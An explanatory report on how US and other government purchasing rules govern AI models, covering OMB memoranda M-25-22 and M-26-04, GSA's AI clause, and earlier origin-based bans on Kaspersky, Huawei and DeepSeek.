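# How Government and Company Purchasing Rules Govern the Safety of AI Models

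## How purchasing rules come to govern AI models

A purchasing rule, also called a procurement rule, is a law, policy or contract term that sets what an institution may buy or use, and on what conditions. Governments and companies have long applied such rules to goods such as office chairs and aircraft, and now apply them to AI models too. The contracts are large enough to give suppliers a reason to comply. *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024) puts US federal contracts with companies whose services rely on AI at over $2 billion in fiscal year 2022.

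Some of these conditions have no counterpart in general law. No federal statute requires developers to make their language models politically neutral. But *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04), a 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), now requires most federal agencies that buy a language model to include terms on neutrality and truthfulness in the contract.

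### One purchase, from request to removal

Suppose a civilian federal agency wants a language model to summarise the files of people appealing a decision on their benefits. Most of the rules for this purchase come from OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22.

The request goes to a team that the agency must convene, normally including people who know purchasing, cybersecurity, privacy and law. The team makes an initial judgment about whether the use is "high-impact", meaning that officials will base decisions about people's rights or access to services mainly on the model's output. A summary that an examiner relies on could well qualify, which would trigger extra risk-management duties.

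The supplier must also be eligible. If Congress or an agency has put a company or product on a prohibited list, the contracting officer, who signs for the government, ordinarily cannot make the purchase, however well the product performs. For other foreign AI, M-25-22 sets only a preference. It directs agencies to "maximize the use" of AI developed and produced in the United States, as far as the law allows.

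The agency then looks at evidence. Under M-26-04 it must ask for four things: an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary (typically of training, known risks and test scores), guidance for users, and a channel for complaints about outputs. Almost all of this is the supplier's own account. Self-attestation relies entirely on the supplier's word, since the supplier states that it meets a requirement and nobody outside checks. Until January 2026, agencies had to collect a self-attestation before using certain software, on a "Common Form" described in Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) ended that requirement, made the form optional and left each agency head responsible for deciding what proof is enough.

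The agency must also test the product itself "to the greatest extent practicable". The qualifier matters because Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues found that agencies had limited capacity to evaluate AI systems and relied on the vendors. A model that does badly in these tests can lose to a competitor at this stage, but an agency with nobody able to run them may never find out that the model performs badly.

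A different official decides whether the system may run. Any AI system operated by or for an agency needs an "authorization to operate" before deployment. M-25-22 covers this step under contract administration, after the award, so an agency can award a contract for a model that is never deployed.

An approved list names products that staff or agencies may buy or use without a fresh review, so that agencies don't have to negotiate every purchase from scratch. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, does something similar with its OneGov agreements, which set terms for government customers in general. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) reported in October 2026 on an agreement with a Maryland firm that offers discounts on licences and pilots until September 2028. A discount is not evidence of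 safety, and an agency still has to authorize the system for itself. The choice between an approved and a prohibited list matters most for products that nobody has reviewed, which are allowed under a prohibited list but not under an approved one.

The next step is the contract, though GSA may have already settled much of it during listing. Under M-25-22, the contract must permanently bar the supplier from training publicly or commercially available AI on the agency's non-public data without explicit consent. It must also let the agency keep testing the AI and protect the agency's ability to switch suppliers. The seller is often a reseller with no control over the model, so many contracts contain a flow-down, which requires a contractor to impose the same terms on its own suppliers. If the developer refuses those terms, the agency cannot buy the model, even if the reseller accepts them.

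Once the model is in use, the agency monitors it, for example quarterly or twice a year. When the agency runs its own evaluations, it must use test data that the supplier cannot see and that resemble the real files. Chief information officers at most large agencies must also advise the agency head whether to "continue, modify, or terminate" technology programs, according to Mondaq's *OMB Issues New Policy on Federal IT Transparency and Acquisition Oversight* (2026).

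Agencies may remove a model because of its cost, changed needs or declining performance, and OMB wants them to set the criteria in advance where they can. M-26-04 also tells agencies to mark its transparency requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can take the harsher step of terminating a supplier's contract for default if the supplier refuses to correct a violation.

Many AI tools never go through this process. M-25-22 excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text. The gap is wider in cities. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reports, from interviews with 19 employees in seven US cities, that staff could acquire free or cheap AI tools without the usual review because only purchases above a cost threshold required it. Price is a poor proxy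 for risk when a chatbot can be free. The sample leaned towards large cities, and smaller ones may well have fewer staff to catch tools that skip review.

### Where a model comes from, and how it behaves

How a purchasing rule applies also depends on how the buyer gets the model. With a hosted service, the model runs on a provider's computers and the buyer reaches it over the internet, so the provider receives the buyer's data. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, though the training data and code may stay secret. An agency that runs such a model on its own machines need not send the developer anything. It may also have no contract with the developer, in which case a rule that works through contract terms cannot apply. OMB acknowledges this limit in M-26-04, whose requirements do not bind agencies that acquire a model under a free, open-source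 licence, though those agencies should still carry out due diligence.

The second distinction is between provenance and assurance. Provenance is where a model comes from: who developed, owns and controls it, in which country, and which earlier models it was built from. Assurance is evidence from testing or inspection that the model behaves safely and securely in its intended use.

Rules based on a model's origin and rules based on its test results can lead to opposite choices. Suppose the benefits agency is choosing between two models. An American company developed the first in the United States and offers it as a hosted service. When the agency tests it on old appeal files, its summaries repeatedly omit the medical evidence that decided the case. The second is an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, which the agency runs on its own isolated computers, and it makes few serious errors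 on the same files. Under a rule that admits only American models, the agency would choose the first, but if it considered only the test results, it would choose the second. Neither rule is enough on its own, because a test covers only the faults that testers thought to look for, and a model's American origin does not prevent it from omitting evidence that a claimant needs.

Federal paperwork already separates where a model was developed from how it performs in tests. Under the optional extra questions in M-26-04, an agency can ask a supplier whether any training or development took place outside the United States, and in which country. It can also ask for the results of the supplier's tests for bias, honesty and accuracy. An agency can ask for either without the other.

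### From statute to contract clause

A US purchasing rule gets its force from a chain of documents, each more specific than the last. Congress passes a statute, and the Office of Management and Budget turns it into instructions to agencies, sometimes also under a presidential executive order. Officials then write those instructions into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers the whole government, and into supplements such as the General Services Administration's. These regulations contain clauses, which bind a company only once a contracting officer puts them in its contract.

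The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 directed OMB to find a way to align AI contracts with federal guidance on AI use, which OMB currently does through its memorandum M-25-22. GSA's AI clause shows how these rules reach individual contracts. Its first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), took its definition of an AI system from the Act and its definition of an American AI system from M-25-22, and stated that contracting officers "must insert" the clause.

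OMB issued M-25-22 on 3 April 2025 to replace a Biden-era memorandum, M-24-18. It took effect for purchases 180 days later and, according to the National Law Review, covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025. It also applies to older contracts when an agency uses an option to renew or extend them. It does not cover the intelligence agencies or AI that forms part of a national security system, so it excludes many of the uses where a failure would be worst.

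OMB does not appear to have replaced the memorandum since. The White House list of OMB memoranda still included it in July 2026 with no successor, and OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026), an entry from the same month, treats it as current. In December 2025, OMB added the terms on neutrality and truthfulness through M-26-04, which it describes as a complement to the earlier memorandum. M-26-04 will lapse after two years unless OMB extends it.

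### Regulation by contract

Purchasing rules are not officially regulation. OMB says in M-25-22 that the memo does not govern how agencies regulate AI use outside government, and no company has to sell to the government. People still call these rules de facto regulation, for three reasons.

The most obvious reason purchasing rules can govern AI models is that they are binding. A supplier that has signed a contract must comply or risk losing its payment and the contract, a quicker sanction than most regulators have.

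Purchasing rules can also affect customers who never agreed to them. In April 2026, OMB told agencies to buy more standard commercial products, according to ExecutiveGov's *OMB Issues Memo to Increase Commercial Procurement Across Federal Agencies*. The government therefore increasingly buys the same products as other customers. If a supplier trains one model for all its customers, a federal condition on training changes the model for all of them. But a supplier can meet many conditions by adding separate instructions or an output filter for government accounts only, and other customers then see no change.

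Contract terms spread among state and local governments when one state negotiates a contract and others adopt it without running their own competition. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) warns that this locks many jurisdictions into the same terms. Those terms can act as de facto regulation, but they may regulate very little. In AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, the paper classed 77% of provisions as boilerplate, with 3.0% on cybersecurity and 2.4% on fairness and accountability.

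The third reason is that purchasing rules face fewer procedural requirements. An agency that regulates must usually publish a proposal and take public comments, but *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) points out that the Administrative Procedure Act exempts matters relating to contracts from that duty. GSA's AI clause is an example. GSA released the first draft in March 2026 through a routine update of its standing supplier contracts and gave the public two weeks to respond, according to *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (Sheppard Mullin, 2026). It later extended the deadline and took comments on a second draft. In the autumn, it issued the clause as a "deviation" from its regulations, which contracting officers could use at once, with formal rulemaking to follow at an unknown date (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*,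 2026). The public had a say and GSA changed the text, but GSA chose how much of a say to allow and did not have to finish a rulemaking before the clause took effect.

### Whether buying a model makes policy

Mulligan and Bamberger, two scholars at Berkeley, argue that a government makes policy when it buys a machine-learning system, even if it attaches no conditions, because the product already has policy choices built into it.

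Mulligan and Bamberger's leading case is COMPAS, software that Wisconsin courts used in sentencing to estimate whether a defendant would offend again. A defendant named Loomis challenged it, partly over its treatment of gender, which Wisconsin law does not allow as a sentencing factor. The state said the software compared each offender with a "norming" group of the same gender, but no court could establish during the litigation how gender entered the score. In 2017 the US Solicitor General conceded that the use of gender raised a serious constitutional question, but advised the Supreme Court against taking the case because it was unclear how COMPAS handled gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that Wisconsin had ever deliberated on how the software should treat gender, and the vendor seems to have made that decision.

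The general argument is that a government that buys such a system adopts a policy without recorded reasons, outside expertise or public involvement. Whoever designs the system has to choose what it predicts, which data it learns from, what kind of model to use, how to weigh a false alarm against a miss, and how staff will see the result. Each choice settles, for thousands of cases, something an official would otherwise have decided. Purchasing law hardly addresses these choices. It deals mainly with price, competition and fairness to bidders, and generally only a losing bidder can go to court.

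Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat such purchases as policymaking, at least where a system's design limits the discretion officials have later. An agency that could not give reasons for the important design choices would then be acting in an "arbitrary and capricious" way, which is a ground on which US courts strike down agency decisions. They propose shared teams of government technologists, published impact assessments, and "contestable" systems that show users which value judgments are built in.

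The opposing view is that a buyer is only choosing what it needs. An agency that orders a summariser is arranging its own work, as it does when it rents an office, and it would buy very little if every order needed a comment period. A buyer may also properly have aims beyond price. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, accepts in *Tech Nonprofits to Feds* (2026) that using purchasing for policy goals is "time-honored and often appropriate". It objects to the content of GSA's first draft, which it says would have made suppliers disable their own safeguards. The problem EFF describes is nearly the reverse of the one with COMPAS, where Wisconsin asked too little of its vendor.

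Whether the buyer's view is enough depends on who bears the consequences of the design. It is enough when a clumsy drafting tool wastes the agency's own time, but not for Loomis, who had no part in the purchase and could not find out what had been decided about him through it. So for high-impact uses, Mulligan and Bamberger have the stronger argument.

Their remedy is harder to apply to general-purpose models. COMPAS did one job, so Wisconsin could have examined its policy at the time of purchase. An agency may buy a language model to draft emails and, a year later, use it to summarise appeals without a new purchase. The decision that matters is then whether to permit the new use. At the Department of Homeland Security, one official can now make that decision. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department's October 2026 directive lets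 its chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, including the list of prohibited uses.

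## Earlier bans on foreign software and network equipment

An origin rule is a purchasing rule that admits, prefers or excludes a product because of where it comes from. Such rules are older than AI contracts. From 2017 the United States used them against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, and soon after against Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of network equipment. Britain instead inspected Huawei's products for almost ten years before it also excluded the company.

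### Kaspersky and Russian law

In 2017 Kaspersky was, by its own account, one of the world's four largest cybersecurity vendors. The Moscow-based company had customers across the US government, which it lost in stages. First, on 11 July, GSA removed it from a list of approved vendors, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Alert* (2017). The removal did not affect copies that agencies were already running.

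In September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued a compulsory directive on Kaspersky products to civilian agencies. The directive, *BOD 17-01*, gave agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky-branded products on their systems, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to begin it. Three months later, Congress passed a broader ban in Section 1634 of the defense act for fiscal year 2018. From 1 October 2018, it barred every part of the government from using anything that Kaspersky had developed or provided "in whole or in part". That wording covers Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, which the directive did not. The ban also applies to the military and intelligence systems that the directive left out.

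Judge Tatel's opinion in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018) sets out three reasons a DHS official gave Congress for the directive. Some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, Russian law let intelligence agencies compel the company's help and intercept traffic on Russian networks, and antivirus software has broad access to any computer it protects. None of these reasons was a flaw in the software. American antivirus products have equally broad access, so that access counted against Kaspersky only in combination with the other two reasons.

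There was little public evidence of harm. The University of Hawaii West Oahu's *Global Weekly Executive Summary, 22 SEPT 2017* noted that nobody had publicly offered evidence of compromised data or collusion with Moscow. Kaspersky Lab (2018) pointed out in a court complaint that DHS officials had told Congress there was no conclusive evidence that the company had ever facilitated a breach of government systems. The most specific allegation came in October 2017, when the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky software to find secret National Security Agency files on a home computer and steal them. Kaspersky confirmed that its software had copied secret files from such a computer while looking for malware, but said it had deleted them and had not shared them with anyone.

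Officials may have known more than they published. When a senator asked the heads of six intelligence agencies whether they would install Kaspersky on their own computers, all six said no. Their answers are some evidence of a risk, but outsiders cannot check the information behind them.

An expert witness told a House subcommittee that Kaspersky's intentions hardly mattered, since Russian surveillance law could give the state access to federal computers without the company's willing help. Kaspersky disputed the legal argument too, according to Firstpost's *Cybersecurity concerns lead Trump administration to order the removal of Kaspersky products*. It said its critics had misread Russian data-sharing laws, and that these applied only to communications services.

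Kaspersky sued, arguing that Section 1634 was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial. The US Constitution forbids such laws. Courts distinguish punishments from ordinary burdens mainly by asking whether the law reasonably serves a purpose other than punishment. In November 2018, a federal appeals court found that Section 1634 did. Judge Tatel wrote that Congress may remove a risk without waiting for it to cause "empirically provable consequences".

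Kaspersky had suggested gentler options, including debarment, the ordinary procedure for excluding a contractor, which gives the company more safeguards. Tatel answered that debarment stops only new contracts and would have left the installed software in place. Kaspersky also suggested a general law covering any security company that does business or keeps servers in Russia. The court accepted that many companies operate in Russia, but held that Congress could reasonably see Kaspersky's ties as different in degree and in kind.

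The case ended before trial, so the court never examined whether Russia had actually used the software. The judges emphasised that the government had stopped only its own use and that everyone else could still buy Kaspersky products.

That freedom ended in 2024, when the *Final Determination* (2024) of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security barred Kaspersky from making new sales of antivirus and cybersecurity products to anyone in the United States starting 20 July, and from supplying updates starting 29 September. According to JD Supra's *Commerce Department Bans Kaspersky*, people could legally keep the software, but at their own risk. Without updates, antivirus software soon stops recognising new threats, so few customers had much reason to keep it.

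The bureau's reasoning is the fullest public statement of the case against Kaspersky. The bureau first argued that the company had to comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service, because it developed its software largely in Russia, a Russian entity held the intellectual property, and the founder and majority owner lived there. Kaspersky did not dispute this in its responses, though its position in 2017 was quite different. The bureau then considered what the FSB could ask Kaspersky to do. Antivirus software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can read any file. Its maker can also change it at any time through an update, or withhold an update so that chosen customers stay vulnerable.

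The bureau wrote that the risk depended only on whether Kaspersky's products "can be used strategically to cause harm to the United States", not on how well they caught viruses. Kaspersky offered to change its US staffing and operations and to add technical safeguards. The bureau rejected the staffing changes because employees in Russia would still have had access to the systems, and the technical safeguards because they could not stop the company from deliberately withholding updates. The bureau's detailed answers are in a confidential appendix.

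The case for the ban therefore rested on the supplier's exposure to Russian law, which no improvement in the software could have changed. That is a defensible reason to ban antivirus software, which has complete access to a computer and is constantly updated, but it would be a much weaker reason to ban a product with little access. The bureau made roughly this distinction when it left Kaspersky's training courses, threat reports and purely informational consulting legal.

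### Section 889 and the difference between buying and using

Huawei and ZTE make the base stations, routers and switches that carry phone and internet traffic. The House Intelligence Committee warned in 2012 that their equipment threatened American networks. Many small rural carriers kept installing it because it was cheap and worked, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, which in 2026 compared Chinese AI models with Huawei.

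The US government has not published technical proof of a backdoor that Huawei built for the Chinese state. In November 2026, however, a federal jury found Huawei guilty on 10 criminal charges in a trial over its business in Iran and the theft of technology (Baburajan K, *Huawei Convicted on 10 Criminal Charges in US Trial Over Iran Business*, 2026). The verdict is evidence about the company's honesty, which matters to a buyer who has to rely on its statements, but not about what its base stations do.

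Section 889 of the defense act for fiscal year 2019 names five Chinese companies. Besides Huawei and ZTE, they are Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua, which make radios and surveillance cameras. The section has two main prohibitions:

- **Part A**, in force since August 2019, concerns what the government buys. An agency may not obtain equipment or services that use the named companies' products as a substantial or essential component, or as critical technology.
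- **Part B**, in force since August 2020, concerns what contractors use. An agency may not sign a contract with a company that uses such equipment, even if the equipment has nothing to do with government work.

Part B uses federal contracts to change what companies buy for themselves. Suppose a consulting firm advises a federal agency from its Washington office and has a Huawei router in its Madrid office. Part A does not apply, because nothing the firm delivers to the agency contains Huawei equipment. Under Part B, however, the firm must replace the router or give up the contract, unless an exception or a waiver covers it.

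The meaning of "use" was unclear for years. In June 2026 the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which writes the government-wide purchasing regulations, proposed a clarification. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework for Security and Supply Chain* (2026) reports that none of the following would count as use on its own: commercial sales, maintenance, testing, warranty services or an employee's use of a personal device. Most of the prohibitions would also apply to subcontractors under the proposal, but Part B would not, so a subcontractor could keep a Huawei router that the main contractor could not.

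The government mostly relies on self-attestation to enforce origin rules, as it does for safety rules, even though a product's origin might seem easier to verify than its safety. Under the proposal, a bidder would declare its compliance by submitting an offer. It would first have to make a "reasonable inquiry", which covers accessible information already in its possession and does not require an audit. If it found a prohibited product, it would have 72 hours to report it.

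The Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, applies an extra equipment ban to nuclear deterrence and homeland defence. Even there, its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) lets contracting officers rely on a supplier's statement that it does not provide the banned equipment, unless the officers have an independent reason to doubt it.

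Waivers to Section 889 gave buyers more time, but they were not granted for good test results. An agency head could grant a contractor one waiver of up to two years if the contractor disclosed where the equipment was and submitted a plan to phase it out. That power expired in August 2022, though the Director of National Intelligence can still grant waivers. For its nuclear and homeland defence missions, the Pentagon allows one waiver, lasting one year, and the Secretary must certify to Congress that the department is removing the equipment. None of these arrangements allowed a supplier to keep Huawei equipment indefinitely by showing that it was secure.

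Every contractor had to search for Huawei equipment, including the many that had none. When the government issued its interim rule for Part B in 2020, it estimated that compliance would cost contractors more than $11 billion in the first year and more than $2 billion in each later year. Much of the estimated cost was for confirming that contractors had nothing to report.

### Paying carriers to remove equipment

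Section 889 does not apply to rural phone companies that sell nothing to the government, so the federal government used subsidies to influence them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred carriers from spending federal subsidies on Huawei and ZTE equipment, and Congress created a programme, commonly called "rip and replace", to reimburse smaller carriers for removing, replacing and destroying any they already had.

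The reimbursement program was short of money from the start. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) puts the approved cost estimates at $4.98 billion, but Congress first provided only $1.9 billion. Congress did not authorise a loan for the missing $3.08 billion until December 2024. The FCC distributed the new money in May 2025, and most carriers then had until 8 May 2026 to finish.

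Most of them missed that deadline. By 15 June 2026, carriers had certified that the work was complete for 53 (42%) of the 126 applications from companies with two million customers or fewer. The total had been 13 in the FCC's previous report, in December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Only 12 applications had completed the close-out process. The FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims by late May, about 30% of the estimated cost.

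The FCC gave 26 carriers more time to replace equipment in May and four more in June (Neenan, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*, 2026), and it granted further extensions later in the year (FCC, 2026). About 35% of carriers reported trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% six months earlier. Others were short of workers, lost time to bad weather or were waiting for permits, including some for work on federal land. The FCC at first denied applications from Level 3, a much larger company, for lack of funds. Level 3 later received enough to cover about 30% of its estimated costs and has until May 2027.

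Funding is no longer the obstacle. In September 2026 the FCC repaid the whole loan with proceeds from a spectrum auction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026).

The removal of equipment is also hard to confirm. In May 2026 the FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty against Stealth Communications, which had refused to let inspectors into two sites. Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* reports that a Utah provider admitted it could not confirm it had properly destroyed its foreign equipment and paid $11,000 to settle. These sums are small next to a programme of almost $5 billion, but a carrier that breaks the rules and does not correct the violation may also have to repay everything it received.

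### Britain's attempt to inspect Huawei

Britain had let Huawei into its national networks in the 2000s and wanted to manage the risk without banning the company. In 2010 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury. Huawei owned and funded the centre. Its staff held British security clearances and took technical direction from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and later from GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). They read Huawei's source code, tested the products that British carriers used, and told the carriers about flaws. An oversight board, chaired by a senior GCHQ official and with Huawei among its members, published annual assessments from 2015.

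In its first three reports, the board was satisfied that the arrangement worked. In 2018 it said it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risk, and it repeated this in 2019 and 2020.

The main reason was that the centre could not confirm that equipment in the field ran the code it had inspected. Programmers write source code, and a build process turns it into the binary file that a machine runs. If that process is repeatable, an inspector can build the inspected source and check that the result matches the file on the carriers' equipment. Huawei's build process was too disorderly for this check. Huawei also relied on another company's old operating system, which was due to lose ordinary support in 2020.

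The faults looked like poor engineering. In one version of Huawei's base-station software, the centre found 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. Repairing a flaw in one copy leaves it in all the others. In 2019 the centre found flaws in broadband equipment serious enough for British carriers to take extraordinary measures, and Huawei's repair introduced another major problem. The NCSC said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

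That finding does less to clear Huawei than it seems to, because any attacker who finds a careless flaw can exploit it, including the Chinese state, and a deliberate flaw can look just like a careless one. The public also couldn't tell whether Huawei's code was worse than that of its main competitors, Ericsson and Nokia, because Britain had no similar centre for them and published no comparable account of their code.

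In January 2020 the British government decided to allow Huawei a limited role in 5G networks, barring it from the sensitive core and capping its share of the rest at 35%. In May the United States changed its export rules to cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar chips and suppliers, and that the centre could no longer expect to manage the security of those products. In July the government banned carriers from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers expected the January and July restrictions together to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

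Britain's official reason for excluding Huawei was that it could no longer be confident the company's equipment was secure, and the inspectors' own doubts made that credible. But American pressure and a revolt among Conservative members of Parliament also pushed the government towards exclusion. The centre had found no new fault that summer, and a US government decision about chips settled the matter.

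### Kaspersky's transparency centres

Kaspersky also offered inspection, but on its own terms. In October 2017, a month after the DHS directive, it announced that it would let outsiders review its source code, software updates and threat-detection rules at "transparency centres". The first opened in Zurich in 2018, and others followed in Europe, Asia and the Americas. The company also began moving customers' data to Switzerland, and the Bureau of Industry and Security accepts that Swiss servers store and process threat data from North American users.

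The British centre was a much stronger arrangement than Kaspersky's transparency centres. It had permanent staff who could spend years on one supplier, and a board that published unwelcome findings. Visitors to a transparency centre come for a limited time under conditions that Kaspersky sets, and no independent board reports on what they see. However, Kaspersky let visitors build the software and compare the result with the version it shipped to customers. Huawei's disorderly build process had prevented the British centre from making that comparison.

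None of this persuaded the US government. The public part of the 2024 determination mentions the Swiss servers only as a sign of foreign involvement in the business, but its general objections still apply to code review. It objects that Kaspersky's leaders could change the company's internal data policies, and that its engineers, mostly outside the United States, could design a vulnerability into the code. A reviewer might find such a vulnerability, but reading the code could not reveal a decision made months later to send a protective update to one customer and not another.

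### Exclusion orders under the 2018 Act

Banning Kaspersky's software required an act of Congress, partly because debarment could not remove software that agencies already had. In December 2018, weeks after the appeals court noted this limit, Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which lets the executive branch exclude a supplier and remove its products without new legislation.

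The process has several steps, which Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) describes. Anyone inside or outside government can refer a supplier or product to the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a body of officials from several agencies. The council reviews public and secret information and may recommend an order. The Secretary of Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. If all three act, the order covers the whole executive branch. An exclusion order bars a supplier from future purchases at any level of the supply chain, and a removal order makes agencies take out what they already have. The supplier's only recourse against a final order is a federal appeals court in Washington. (A single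 agency's power to exclude a supplier from its own purchases is separate, as Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council Releases Multiple RFO Proposed Rules* points out.)

The first public order came in September 2025, almost seven years after the Act. The Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis, a Swiss-based cybersecurity company according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, and ordered the removal of its products. The order has no end date, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). It covers only the intelligence agencies and systems that hold a category of highly classified intelligence. Within days, however, GSA told its standing suppliers that it would apply the order to their contracts, which agencies of all kinds use to buy. The order thus reached civilian purchases that the Secretary of Homeland Security had not ruled on.

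The order excluding Acronis gives no reason, as the National Law Review noted, whereas Commerce publicly explained why it distrusted Kaspersky. Outsiders cannot tell whether the government found a flaw, objected to an owner or knew of some misconduct, so other suppliers cannot learn from the order what to fix. Acronis was excluded despite its Swiss headquarters, but that alone does not show whether provenance decided the case.

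Contractors must do much of the enforcement. Crowell's *Off the Supply Chain* says they must check a government website for new orders at least every three months and, under the clause then in force, report any prohibited product within three business days. Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025) notes that the order's "active date" was 11 July 2025, about two months before anyone outside government could read it.

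### Speed, cost and hidden components

The fastest of these measures named one company and did not require the government to prove anything against it. DHS gave agencies 90 days to start removing Kaspersky software, and Congress passed its ban within the year. Measures that required an investigation, or had to work for many suppliers, took far longer. Commerce banned Kaspersky's sales almost three years after the Justice Department's referral. The rules that put Section 889 into contracts were still interim in June 2026, nearly eight years after the statute, although they bound contractors throughout. Some of the delay was bureaucratic, but some came from gathering evidence and letting the supplier answer, steps the government can skip when it bans a company by name.

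The cost depended mostly on how much equipment was already in place. An agency can replace the antivirus software on a computer in minutes, but a carrier has to order new radios and find a crew to climb the tower, often in a place with a short building season. The six years between the 2012 warning about Huawei and Section 889 were expensive because carriers kept buying equipment that the government later paid to remove. Canada is having similar trouble. *Bell, Telus unclear on timeline for removing Huawei equipment* (Legree, 2026) reports that two of the country's largest carriers would not commit to the government's original deadline for removing the equipment.

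Hidden components weaken a ban because a buyer who checks only for a brand name will miss them. Other companies sold Kaspersky's software under their own labels, and the Commerce Department's determination cited this as an added danger because users would not know whose code they were running. The DHS directive did not cover such code. The 2024 ban does, but enforcing it still requires finding the code.

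US rules have since extended to more of the components inside products. Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Implement Prohibition on Acquisition* (2026) describes a ban on products containing chips from three Chinese manufacturers, which will take effect in December 2027, five years after Congress passed it. The FCC plans to extend its own list of banned equipment to the parts inside a device, according to Law360's *FCC Wants To Extend Covered List's Reach To Components*. Each extension closes a gap and gives suppliers more components to trace. A House inquiry in August 2026 still found gaps in the effort to remove Chinese telecom risks from complex private networks, as DiMolfetta reported in *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks* (2026).

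Inspection is weak in a different way, because it covers only one version of a product at one time. The British centre could not confirm that it had the right version, and then the chips changed. Kaspersky could alter its software daily. Even so, the British inspectors found flaws that carriers could act on, whereas a rule based on a supplier's origin reveals no flaws. Section 889 does not require anyone to test the equipment that replaces Huawei's. In 2024 US officials discovered that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, had broken into several large American carriers. The hackers got in partly through routers made by Cisco, an American company. They used stolen passwords and, in at least one case, a flaw that Cisco had fixed in 2018 but the carrier had not patched.

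## Purchasing rules based on where a model comes from

A ban on an AI model is harder to define than a ban on a Huawei base station, because a model can reach a buyer in several forms and a ban that covers one can miss the others. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models became famous in January 2025, offers a phone app that officials can install and a hosted service that programmers can connect to government software. DeepSeek receives whatever users type into either one, but it receives nothing if an agency downloads the model's weights and runs them on its own computers or an American cloud provider's. Another company can also train those weights further and sell the result, called a derivative model, under a new name.

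### Bans now in force

The first bans mostly covered the app and the hosted service. On 31 January 2025, Taiwan's digital ministry told government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use DeepSeek's AI service because it sent data across the border. Four days later, Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered federal agencies to remove and block "DeepSeek products, applications and web services". The department argued, much as the United States had about Kaspersky, that the company collected a great deal of data and that a foreign government could order it to hand the data over. Several South Korean ministries, including defence, blocked DeepSeek on work computers that week. Texas banned it from government-issued devices, and New York and Virginia followed in February.

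An agency that runs the weights on its own machines sends no data abroad, so the main reason for these bans does not apply. Most of the bans also do not clearly cover this use. A state ban on an app does not stop a state university from running DeepSeek's weights in its own data centre, and it is even further from covering a derivative that an American company sells under another name.

South Korea's privacy regulator took a different approach from the ministries. In February 2025 DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there while the regulator examined how the company handled personal data. The app returned in April after DeepSeek changed its privacy terms. Unlike a ban based on origin, the regulator's review gave DeepSeek a condition it could meet, although the review was not a purchasing rule.

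The United States has no government-wide statute against Chinese models. Some agencies, such as NASA, told staff in early 2025 not to use DeepSeek, but civilian agencies as a whole have only OMB's preference for American AI. Congress went further for the military in Section 1532 of the defense act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. The section gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to require "the exclusion and removal of covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices, according to the text in AGORA's *Guidance and Prohibition on Use of Certain Artificial Intelligence*.

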